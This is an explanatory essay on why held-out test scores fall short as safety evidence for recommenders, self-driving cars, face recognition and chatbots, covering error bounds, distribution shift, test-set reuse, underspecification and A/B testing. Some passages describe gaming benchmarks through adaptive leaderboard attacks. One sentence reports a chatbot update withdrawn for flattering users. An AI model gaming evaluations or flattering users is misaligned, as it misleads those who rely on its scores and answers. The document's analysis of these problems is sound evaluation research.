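# Where held-out testing falls short for deployed deep learning: recommender systems, self-driving cars, face recognition and conversational bots

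## How the four systems are tested before release

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that recognises pedestrians, engineers take a neural network, which is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, feed it labelled pictures, and adjust the numbers until its answers agree with the labels. Companies use such networks to choose the posts in a social media feed, drive cars, search photograph collections for a face and hold conversations.

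Engineers cannot easily approve a neural network by reading it. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, uses automatic braking as an example. In conventional software, a designer decides beforehand how the car responds to each radar and speed reading, and colleagues can review the code. In a learned system, nobody has made those decisions explicitly, so developers test the network on examples not used to train it. According to O'Reilly's *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance*, accuracy on such held-out data has for decades been the standard for judging models.

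Whether a high test score is evidence of safety depends on where the test examples came from, how the developers picked the model and what the score measures.

### The held-out test and its error bound

Developers begin by splitting their examples into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers can do whatever they like with the training set, and the models are then ranked by their results on the test set. The split is needed because a program can memorise its training examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a textbook chapter, describes a program that stores every training picture with its label and looks the label up when it is shown the same picture again. It labels every training picture correctly but can only guess at new ones. In practice,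 developers also set aside a third portion, the validation set, for choosing among versions of a model, and keep the test set for the end.

Write f for the trained model, X for an input such as a picture, and Y for the correct answer. A loss function assigns a cost to each answer. In the simplest case the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true error is the average loss over the whole population of cases:

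R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can observe that number, because nobody has the whole population. The test error is the average over the n cases in the test set S, and anybody with the data can compute it:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(x_i), y_i) over the n test cases

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, call these the risk and the empirical risk. The second is useful because it is probably close to the first. Suppose that the developers fixed a single model before anyone looked at the test data, and that the test cases are independent random draws from the population. Then an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability of a gap larger than ε to at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Set that expression equal to a small number δ, solve for ε, and the result is that with probability at least 1−δ

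|R(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(ln(2/0.05) / 100,000) ≈ 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two values because 50,000 is the size of the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. If a model gets 10% of the test pictures wrong, this margin puts its true error between roughly 9.4% and 10.6%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true error for at least 95% of randomly drawn test sets.

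This result is strong given how little it assumes. It holds for any network, however large or obscure, and doesn't depend on the size of the population. But as *Generalization in Classification* points out, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. A margin of one tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.8 million examples.

### What each system predicts and how developers score it

The network in a recommender system predicts the probability that a particular user will click on, like or reply to a particular post or video, or the expected watch time. A first stage that takes less computation cuts millions of items down to hundreds of candidates, the network scores those, and the company's formula combines the predictions into one number per item. Other rules remove forbidden material, space out posts from the same account and insert advertisements. For the held-out test, developers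 usually train the network on logs up to some date and score it on what users clicked afterwards. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, suggests the same split by date for product reviews, so that the test picks up change over time. A common score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen item that users clicked above a randomly chosen item that they ignored. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

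In most self-driving cars, several networks work in sequence. One finds vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and another predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Some newer designs use one large network trained to produce a path directly from sensor data. The car also has backup computers and brakes, limits on where and when it may operate, and sometimes a human at the wheel or at a remote desk. Developers score detection by how well the network's boxes overlap with boxes that people drew around the objects in recorded drives. They score prediction by displacement error, the distance in metres between the forecast position and the position in the recording. Before release, developers also run other kinds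 of test in simulators and on test tracks.

Face recognition software usually uses a neural network to turn each picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares two lists and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. In a police search, it compares one picture, perhaps a frame from a shop's camera, with a gallery of stored faces and returns the closest candidates. A police officer or trained examiner then decides whether any of them is worth pursuing. The usual held-out scores are two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software accepts as the same person, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of one person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate.

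A conversational bot runs on a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on ratings and examples of good answers. People use it through a chat interface, which adds instructions from the company, the earlier turns of the conversation, filters for forbidden material and often tools such as web search. Some tests use questions with known answers and report the percentage correct. For open-ended questions, human graders or a second language model grade the answers or pick the better of two. These grades are harder to verify than a label on a photograph. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on evaluating AI, lists the lack of a ground truth for generated text among the remaining difficult problems.

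### Three conditions for the guarantee

The error bound supports a claim about a released product only under these conditions:

1. The test cases are a random draw from the population that the product meets in use.
2. Nobody chose the model by looking at its results on those cases.
3. The loss counts what matters.

The inequality holds for any population and any loss between 0 and 1, but it gives an error rate only for the population and loss used. If the population is last year's photographs and the loss is one point per wrong label, the developers learn how often the model mislabels photographs from that year.

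The history of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, shows how easily the people represented in a test set can differ from those who will use the system. According to Hardt and Recht, two thousand US Census Bureau employees wrote the original training digits, and five hundred high school students wrote the original test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two sets and split them again. This allowed a clean comparison of learning methods, and the best models now get all but a few of the test digits right. But a company that trained a model on the employees' digits and sold it to schools would still face the difference between the groups that the mixing removed. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data on which developers tested a model and the data it receives in use.

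Even small shifts in the data reduce accuracy. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did substantially worse on the new pictures. Hardt and Recht conclude that generalization, in the sense the theory covers, means doing well on more data from the same source and "decidedly *not*" on data from other sources.

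For larger shifts, Lohn reports figures for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the mid-2010s. It got about 5% of words wrong on clean recordings of people reading aloud, 23% on speakers with Indian accents and 22% on real recordings with background noise. Human transcribers also got worse, to 22% on the accents but only to 12% on the noise. A shift can therefore make a task harder for everybody or mostly for the machine, and you can't tell which from the score on clean speech. Lohn also degraded a thousand ImageNet pictures in ten ways and ran five networks on them. All five did worse with many small patches scattered over a picture than with one large patch covering about the same area, which suggests that snow may be a problem for self-driving cars. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, and Lohn takes this as a reason not to call the networks brittle. Even so, anyone deciding whether to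 approve a product has a held-out figure that is too optimistic by an unknown amount.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, go further, arguing that held-out test images have little statistical foundation. Dataset builders choose a list of categories, then fill each one with images from search engines or new photographs. Pollsters call this quota sampling, and it lacks the guarantees of a random draw. Part of the argument is overstated, however.

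A billion random images would be plenty, even for a population of 10^20, because the bound on sampling error does not depend on population size. Goldman and Tsotsos ask whether a billion images could ever be enough for a population that large, but the problem is that the images are not random. They allow an exception for a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year, provided that next year's X-rays are similar.

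Seldin illustrates the condition on choosing the model with a comparison to archers. A coach lets each archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to the competition. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky, and that shot then overstates how well the archer will do. A test set that developers use repeatedly to choose between models has the same problem. *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) shows where the proof fails, because once the model depends on the test cases, its losses on them are no longer independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. Conversational bots have a variant of this problem, because test questions on the public web can end up in the training text. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, a benchmark has to be public enough for wide adoption but private enough to prevent gaming.

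The loss used to score models on ImageNet gives every misclassification the same weight, however serious the mistake would be in practice. Of the 1,000 categories in the standard test, Hardt and Recht count 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Mistaking one terrier for another therefore counts as much against a model as failing to recognize the scuba diver. That was reasonable for a research competition on telling similar things apart, but it would be a poor way to test a self-driving car's vision system, where failing to recognize a person is a far more serious error than confusing two breeds of dog.

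### What an average hides

Even with the right population and an untouched test set, an error rate is an average that does not show which errors occur or how bad they are. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. Two alarms that are each wrong on 10 nights out of 10,000 have the same error rate, 0.1%, but ten false alarms cost 20,000 kroner and ten missed fires cost 30 million. The costs also depend on the owner. In a house worth 10 million kroner, a missed fire is 5,000 times as expensive as a false alarm, rather than 1,500 times, so the best setting for the same alarm may be different.

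An overall score also doesn't show whether errors cluster. If 1% of the test pictures show snow, a detector that fails on all of them and on nothing else scores 99%, the same as a detector that fails on 1% of pictures in every kind of weather. The first detector would do much worse in a town with long winters. O'Reilly's chapter makes a similar point about the overall AUC, which it says reveals almost nothing about discrimination, privacy harms or security holes, although these are often why systems fail after release.

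Putting the real costs into the loss function is a sensible fix, but it makes the average harder to estimate. When the loss runs from 0 to B instead of from 0 to 1, the margin in Hoeffding's bound grows by a factor of B. For the fire alarm, 50,000 test nights would give the average cost per night only to within about 18,000 kroner, nine times the price of calling the brigade. Sharper inequalities give a smaller margin when the expensive error is rare, but they don't help much if the test set contains hardly any fires.

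### Benchmark error and the failure rates of aircraft and cars

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for airplane makers, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to the severity of its effects. The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody anticipates during the total operating life of all airplanes of a type. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European conditions for aircraft that take off vertically limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours in the stricter category of aircraft, and minor failures to one per thousand.

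The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades a possible malfunction by how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. A function reaches the top level, D, only if it gets the worst grade on all three. Lohn equates level D with roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Steering that acts on its own can be level D, while failed brake lights are level B. Lohn warns that these rates are only a rough guide, particularly for software, for which some of the standards give no probability of error.

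Goldman and Tsotsos put the error of the best ImageNet models at about 1%, even when the model is allowed five guesses per picture. A camera system that classifies ten images per second handles 36,000 in an hour, so it would make 360 errors in that time. Lohn calculates that at the same speed, a model would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in a thousand hours. That failure rate is a lenient level in aviation, and the lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter.

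Lohn acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair. The limits apply to whole functions, not single components, and a system can be more reliable than its parts. Under ISO 26262, engineers can build a level D function from two level B components if the two are independent. A car that misses a pedestrian in one image gets another image a tenth of a second later, and may also have radar. This helps less when the errors are correlated, as they are in successive images of the same pedestrian in the same bad light. Only some of the 360 misclassifications an hour would therefore be dangerous, and the held-out score does not show how many.

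The size of an ordinary test set also limits what even a perfect score can show. If a model makes no errors on 50,000 random images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, at 95% confidence. At ten images per second, that is about two errors an hour. To support a claim of one error in a thousand hours, the model would have to get about 108 million random images right in a row.

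The FAA does not always require a numerical failure probability. It found that evacuations vary too much to calculate one for emergency lighting and escape equipment, so it accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Feeds, face searches and conversations may be more like evacuations than brakes in this respect. It is not obvious what an hourly failure rate would measure when the harm is a wrongful arrest or bad advice.

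Researchers and engineers hold four main views on how to close the gap between a good held-out score and a safe product. Some would add more varied and deliberately difficult data to the held-out test. Others trust results from real use, such as a fleet's record of crashes and miles, or A/B tests, in which the company randomly assigns live users to the old or the new version. Safety engineers tend to start from hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm even if no component has failed. They ask for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the developer has dealt with these hazards. A fourth group thinks that the tests often measure the wrong thing, such as clicks instead of satisfaction, and that better sampling will not fix this.

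## The case for broader held-out tests

People who would rather repair the held-out test than replace it point out that the error bound holds for whatever population the developers sample. If a pedestrian detector does well on daytime photographs but fails in snow, they say, the developers should add photographs of pedestrians in snow to the test set. This is easier and safer than the alternatives because engineers can rerun the test set on every new model, companies can compare results, and nobody gets hurt when a model fails during testing.

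### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Hardt accepts the usual complaints about benchmarks. Fixed tests narrow research, competition for a score encourages gaming, and results often fail to carry over to the real world. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes of such criticisms, "All of this is true." By the rules of statistics, researchers should have kept the test set locked away, but they put it on the internet. For Hardt, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". ImageNet guided progress in image recognition for nearly a decade, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of tiny pictures, such as frogs and trucks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the resulting practice, in which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score.

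Hardt's argument depends on the difference between a model's score and its rank. Scores change even between similar datasets, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Hardt's group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping the same size and number of classes. People had carefully checked ImageNet's pictures, whereas the group selected ImageNot's from a noisy web crawl using only the text of their captions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the well-known network designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same amount on both.

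This is good evidence that benchmarks help researchers choose between models. But a company deciding whether to release a product needs to know more than which model is best, because the best of ten detectors may still miss too many pedestrians. Hardt's defence therefore works as an argument about safety only if developers can make the test data similar enough to real use for the score itself to remain accurate.

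### Why reusing a test set is risky in theory

Hoeffding's bound, as given earlier, covers a single model. Suppose that the developers instead fix k models in advance and want the margin to hold for all of them at once. The probability that at least one model falls outside the margin is at most k times the probability for a single model, so the margin becomes

sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 50,000 test pictures and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.6 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million. Testing many models increases it only slightly, as long as the results don't influence which models the developers try next.

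In practice, test scores do influence later programs, which statisticians call adaptivity. Suppose a thousand programs guess the answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each scores close to 50%, and about 500 of them land slightly above it by luck. A developer combines those 500 into a new program that answers each question by majority vote. Each of the 500 is right slightly more often than wrong on this test, and the vote adds up these small advantages, so the new program scores about 57%. On fresh questions it would score 50%, because it only combines guesses. The developer never saw the answers, but the thousand scores contained some information about them.

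According to Mania and colleagues, for k models fixed in advance and n test pictures, the error is on the order of √(log k / n). A developer who combines models selectively, as in the voting example, can raise it to the order of √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, that is 14 percentage points for a thousand models and 50,000 pictures. With 50,000 models it is 100 points, which makes the guarantee worthless.

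Computer scientists responded by limiting what developers can learn from the test set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposed giving developers access to the data only through a differentially private algorithm, which adds enough noise to its answers that no single example affects them much. Avrim Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a competition leaderboard that publishes a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a clear margin.

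### How much damage reuse did in practice

By the late 2010s, researchers had been reusing ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for about a decade with no such protection. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the new test sets that Hardt and Recht later described. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo site Flickr, took pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to confirm the labels under nearly the same instructions. The new test sets had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

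| Test | Model | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% |

On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop equals roughly five years of progress. The order of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If developers had merely been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have improved on the old test but not on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that such fitting, which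 they call adaptivity, is an unlikely explanation for the drop, though they can't rule out a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

The researchers think the most likely cause of the drop is a slight difference in the pictures. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr photographs. All the labels were correct, and the versions differed only in how many of the workers had picked each picture as an example of its category. In the version where an average of 73% of workers had picked each picture, the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. This detail of the labelling procedure therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best networks that came after AlexNet.

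I think this is the most important result for anyone who wants to rely on broader tests.

It supports their claim that the problem is in the test data. It also means that an accuracy of 83% applies to photographs collected in one particular way. A team that wants to know how accurate a product will be for its real users has to reproduce the conditions of use far more closely than anyone reproduced ImageNet.

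The rebuilt tests both changed the pictures and removed the effect of reuse, so the two effects are hard to separate. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by using data from Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for the scores shown during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Because the split is random, a large gap between a model's two scores points to adaptivity.

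Roelofs and colleagues looked at 120 competitions, each with at least a thousand submissions. The public and private scores nearly always agreed closely, even in a contest with 35,000 submissions. The top entries showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had obvious defects. One competition had a public test set of 90 examples, another had about 4,000 examples that came from only seven people, and a third had not split its data properly at random. The researchers suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples and think distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse of test sets.

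Mania and colleagues explain the small damage partly by the similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures on average, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A developer choosing among similar models has fewer chances to pick one that scores well by chance. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers mostly react only to clear new records, so they behave as if the Ladder were already in place. Mania and colleagues expect that several such explanations are true together.

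### Benchmarks that return many scores

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from tests that give each model a single score. Benchmarks for language models usually report a score for every task, and users weigh the tasks differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this weakens the Ladder explanation. Many more submissions can set a record when there are ten scores and any weighting of them counts than when there is only one score, and each new record reveals a little more about the hidden test data.

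They prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, the required size grows in proportion to √k in the worst case. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks, using a method related to the majority-vote trick. They generated thousands of random rules for deciding which of two language models should answer each question, then used the benchmark's feedback to combine the promising rules into a final system. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score, the final system came first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials. When it revealed each submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least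 as well on every task, the figure was 95.2%. The final system never came first on the held-out questions in any trial.

These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Still, the result is a problem for this view, because broadening a test usually means reporting more scores. A team that checks a driving model in twenty kinds of weather, and shows its developers all twenty results after every change, can't assume that the Kaggle findings apply. It could keep a second set of cases for a final check, or limit the comparisons. If the evaluators answer questions about only one criterion at a time, the penalty for adaptivity in Allouah and Duchi's lower bound reaches the √k scale only when the number of criteria is comparable to k.

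### Ways to broaden the test

The simplest change is to split the existing test set by some feature, such as weather or skin type, and score each part separately. This would expose the detector that fails on every snowy picture and on nothing else. For face recognition, the obvious groups are demographic. But small groups give imprecise scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested a classifier of skin conditions on roughly 4,000 pictures, and one skin type appeared in only 109 of them. Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the whole set and 13 for those 109 pictures. Developers who want a useful score for a rare group have to collect more examples of it.

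They can also collect data from places and dates not used in training, such as a second city for a car, a new camera for a face search or next month's clicks for a feed. Medical researchers call this external validation, and D'Amour and Heller note in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) that it has long been part of medical reporting guidelines.

Stress tests go further by changing the inputs on purpose. ImageNet-C, for example, adds simulated snow, blur and other damage to ImageNet's validation pictures. Other stress tests use matched examples that differ in one detail. D'Amour and colleagues measured whether language models scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". When a change should make no difference, testers don't need to know the right answer, only whether the model's answer stays the same.

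Finally, the organisers of a benchmark can replace its questions regularly, which limits adaptivity and helps with questions that have leaked into the training text. For language models, Hardt's essay also suggests training all of them on the same task data before comparing them, so that no model wins just because it was trained more heavily for the test. But some benchmarks repeatedly collect new examples that the current models get wrong, and the Max Planck Institute group proved that progress on these can stall after a few rounds.

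### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues make the main technical objection. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same held-out score. The developers get one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and they can't tell from the score which one.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infectious disease, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D. If that rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit the early data perfectly. Holding out some of the early days as a test would not help, because both versions predict them equally well. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5% in the second.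 Independent evidence about how long people stay infectious would show which version is right, but more data from the early period would not.

To look for the same problem in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary validation pictures, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The researchers found no clear correlation between a copy's scores on the two sets, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped find one that did well on pixelated pictures.

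The size of the effect varied by test. The highest level of pixelation makes most predictions wrong anyway. For changes in brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, it was about twice as large as on ordinary pictures. A larger network first trained on 300 million pictures was much more accurate on the pixelated pictures, at 55.5%, but its copies still varied far more on damaged pictures than on ordinary ones.

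D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading shortcut in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the label, so any network trained for the best score on those pictures would tend to use them, and the developers needed different pictures. With underspecification, the training data may allow a good solution, but whether the developers get it is partly luck. This matters for products that companies retrain often, because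 an update can make a car's vision worse in fog without changing the held-out score.

Defenders of held-out testing can fairly reply that developers should add the fog pictures to the test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend much the same thing. Underspecification even makes this fix easier, because if many models tie on the ordinary test, developers can choose one that also passes the stress test without giving up accuracy. In a preliminary experiment on predicting kidney injury, a model trained without time-of-day information did just as well on the ordinary test, so it didn't need that shortcut.

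Broader held-out tests work for requirements that somebody has thought of. D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different stress tests were often only weakly correlated, so a model that performs well on blurred images may do badly on snowy ones, and each requirement needs its own test. They also expect that some aspect of a complex model will almost certainly remain underspecified. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can list the requirements that matter for safety. That looks more feasible for face search with a fixed type of camera than for driving on city streets or holding an open-ended conversation. More data also would not help if the score has poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

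On this view, a known failure should not recur once engineers have collected or simulated similar cases, added them to the test suite and refused to release any later version that fails them. They will never finish adding tests because, as D'Amour and Heller note, both the requirements and the world keep changing. Repeated robotaxi recalls for the same kind of fault would count against this view, as would new kinds of serious failure appearing as fast as engineers wrote tests for the old ones.

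## The case for judging systems by their results in use

A list of tests covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. Companies that already run these systems at scale can get around this limit by releasing them carefully and counting what happens. The people and streets a system encounters in service are by definition the right population, so there is no distribution shift between test and use. The count covers the whole product, with its backup brakes, filters and remote staff, and includes injuries from situations that no engineer imagined.

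Online platforms have judged algorithms by their results in use for years. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, call the A/B test the "gold standard" for choosing between algorithms, with offline scores typically used for preliminary screening. Robotaxi companies make a bolder claim. In September 2026, Waymo wrote of its first 270 million driverless miles that "the data is unequivocal". A fleet record measures injuries per mile, so it can be compared with the record of human drivers, whereas nobody knows how to convert a held-out test's errors per image into injuries.

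### How an A/B test and a staged release work

The platform picks an outcome, such as purchases, watch time or the share of users who come back the next week. It assigns each user at random to group A, which keeps the current version, or group B, which gets the new one. It logs the outcome for both groups over days or weeks, then subtracts one average from the other. Because the assignment is random, a holiday or a big news story affects both groups alike. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the new version probably caused it.

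If each version of a system is tested on n users and a share p of them does the thing being measured, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about √(2p(1−p)/n). With 100,000 users per group and p = 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.26 percentage points, which is small enough for measuring clicks. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If the old version seriously harms one user in 100,000 and the new one doubles that rate, the expected result of the same test is one case with the old version and two with the new, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling takes roughly 2.4 million users per group, and the harms also have to be recorded.

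In a staged release, the platform gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, monitors its main metrics and complaints, and raises the share in steps. It can switch back at any point. Robotaxi companies can't randomly assign a city's traffic, but they also expand in stages. Waymo starts in a new city with a specialist in the car, then removes the specialist and carries only employees, then admits the public. In Houston, it carried more than 100,000 people from an interest list between February and August 2026 before opening to everyone. Because small early stages expose few people, they limit how many a bad version can hurt but also produce little evidence about rare harms.

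### How A/B tests mislead

Random assignment removes bias but not noise. Konishi and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons in which version B was truly better. In one setting, the ordinary A/B calculation picked the wrong version 27.49% of the time, while a method that reweighted old logs from version A was wrong only 9.05% of the time. The A/B test measured each version more precisely, but its two estimates came from different users, so their errors were independent. The reweighted estimates shared the same logs, so their errors tended to be in the same direction and partly cancelled when one estimate was subtracted from the other. This flaw in the A/B calculation looks fixable, because the researchers built a similar cancellation into the analysis of A/B data and needed only half as much data for the same error rate.

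More data doesn't help if the test ends too soon. Companies want quick decisions, but a two-week test can't show an effect that takes six months to appear, such as users tiring of a feed or coming to depend on a chatbot. The outcome being measured can also be poorly chosen. Platforms mostly measure engagement, which may not match what users want. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, although the update's A/B tests had looked good.

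Another problem is that users affect one another. The subtraction gives the right answer only if each user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users got. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and it often fails on social platforms. For example, someone in group A, which doesn't have the new version, might see a post because a friend in group B liked it, so the new version changes behaviour in both groups.

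Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a broader version of this at Roblox, the games platform where both work. A company deciding on a launch wants to know

τ* = average outcome if everyone has the new version − average outcome if everyone has the old one

A test that gives the new version to a share ρ of users instead measures

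τ(ρ) = average outcome of the users with the new version − average outcome of the users with the old one, while the two run side by side

Zheng and Zhao define the bias as τ(ρ) − τ*. When ρ is small, the old version still shapes nearly all the conditions in which the test runs. Creators have no reason to change their work for a ranking that 1% of users see. A multiplayer game recommended to that 1% may not have enough players online at once. Both versions also learn mostly from data that the old one generated. They expect the bias to usually favour the old version.

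Zheng and Zhao offer two kinds of live case as evidence. A redesign of the thumbnails in the recommendation feed showed no significant effect in the A/B tests before either phase of its launch, then a positive effect after each. Changes to the ranking formula showed small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards. They give no effect sizes and don't explain how they separated the later gains from the effects of other changes, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. They worry that companies will miss good launches, but the same mechanism is also a safety concern, because a 1% test would also miss a harm that appears only once creators have learned to exploit a new ranking.

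Sharing training data between the groups in an experiment can do worse than shrink the measured effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended more recent content to the treatment group. Users in the control group also began to consume more recent content, although the platform had not changed their algorithm. The platform had assigned whole countries to one group or the other to keep friends from influencing each other across the groups. The effect probably spread through the training data, because the control algorithm was learning from the treatment group's clicks.

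Li and colleagues then ask when this causes the worse algorithm to win the test. In their model, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among items whose appeal it has to learn, and they score it by its regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best item. A greedy algorithm always picks the item with the best average so far. Alone, it can get stuck on a mediocre item after a few unlucky observations, and its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A better algorithm sometimes tries other items, and its regret grows only like log T. When the two share data in an A/B test, the greedy algorithm learns from the other's exploration and its regret stops growing. The other algorithm still loses reward when it explores, so the greedy one wins the test. When the company launches the greedy algorithm to everyone, the exploration stops and performance falls.

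The measured effect has the right sign when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. A company therefore needs to know which case it is in, and Li and colleagues suggest using the staged release to find out. If overall performance drops as the apparent winner gets more traffic, the measured effect probably had the wrong sign. Zheng and Zhao also recommend a stage with a 50/50 split, to see whether the measured effect changes with the share of traffic. Giving each version its own training data would make the comparison cleaner, but it is expensive and leaves each version with less data to learn from.

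### How many miles without a death?

Cars raise a simpler statistical problem, which is that deaths are rare. Let λ be a fleet's true number of deaths per mile, and assume that it stays constant and that fatal crashes are independent. The probability of no deaths in m miles is then e^(−λm). To show at 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, whose rate is λ₀, m has to be so large that a fleet as bad as λ₀ would get through without a death at most 5% of the time:

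e^(−λ₀m) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln(20)/λ₀ ≈ 3/λ₀

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a test distance of about 275 million miles. In their illustration, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quoted this illustration to a mailing list of safety engineers four days after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

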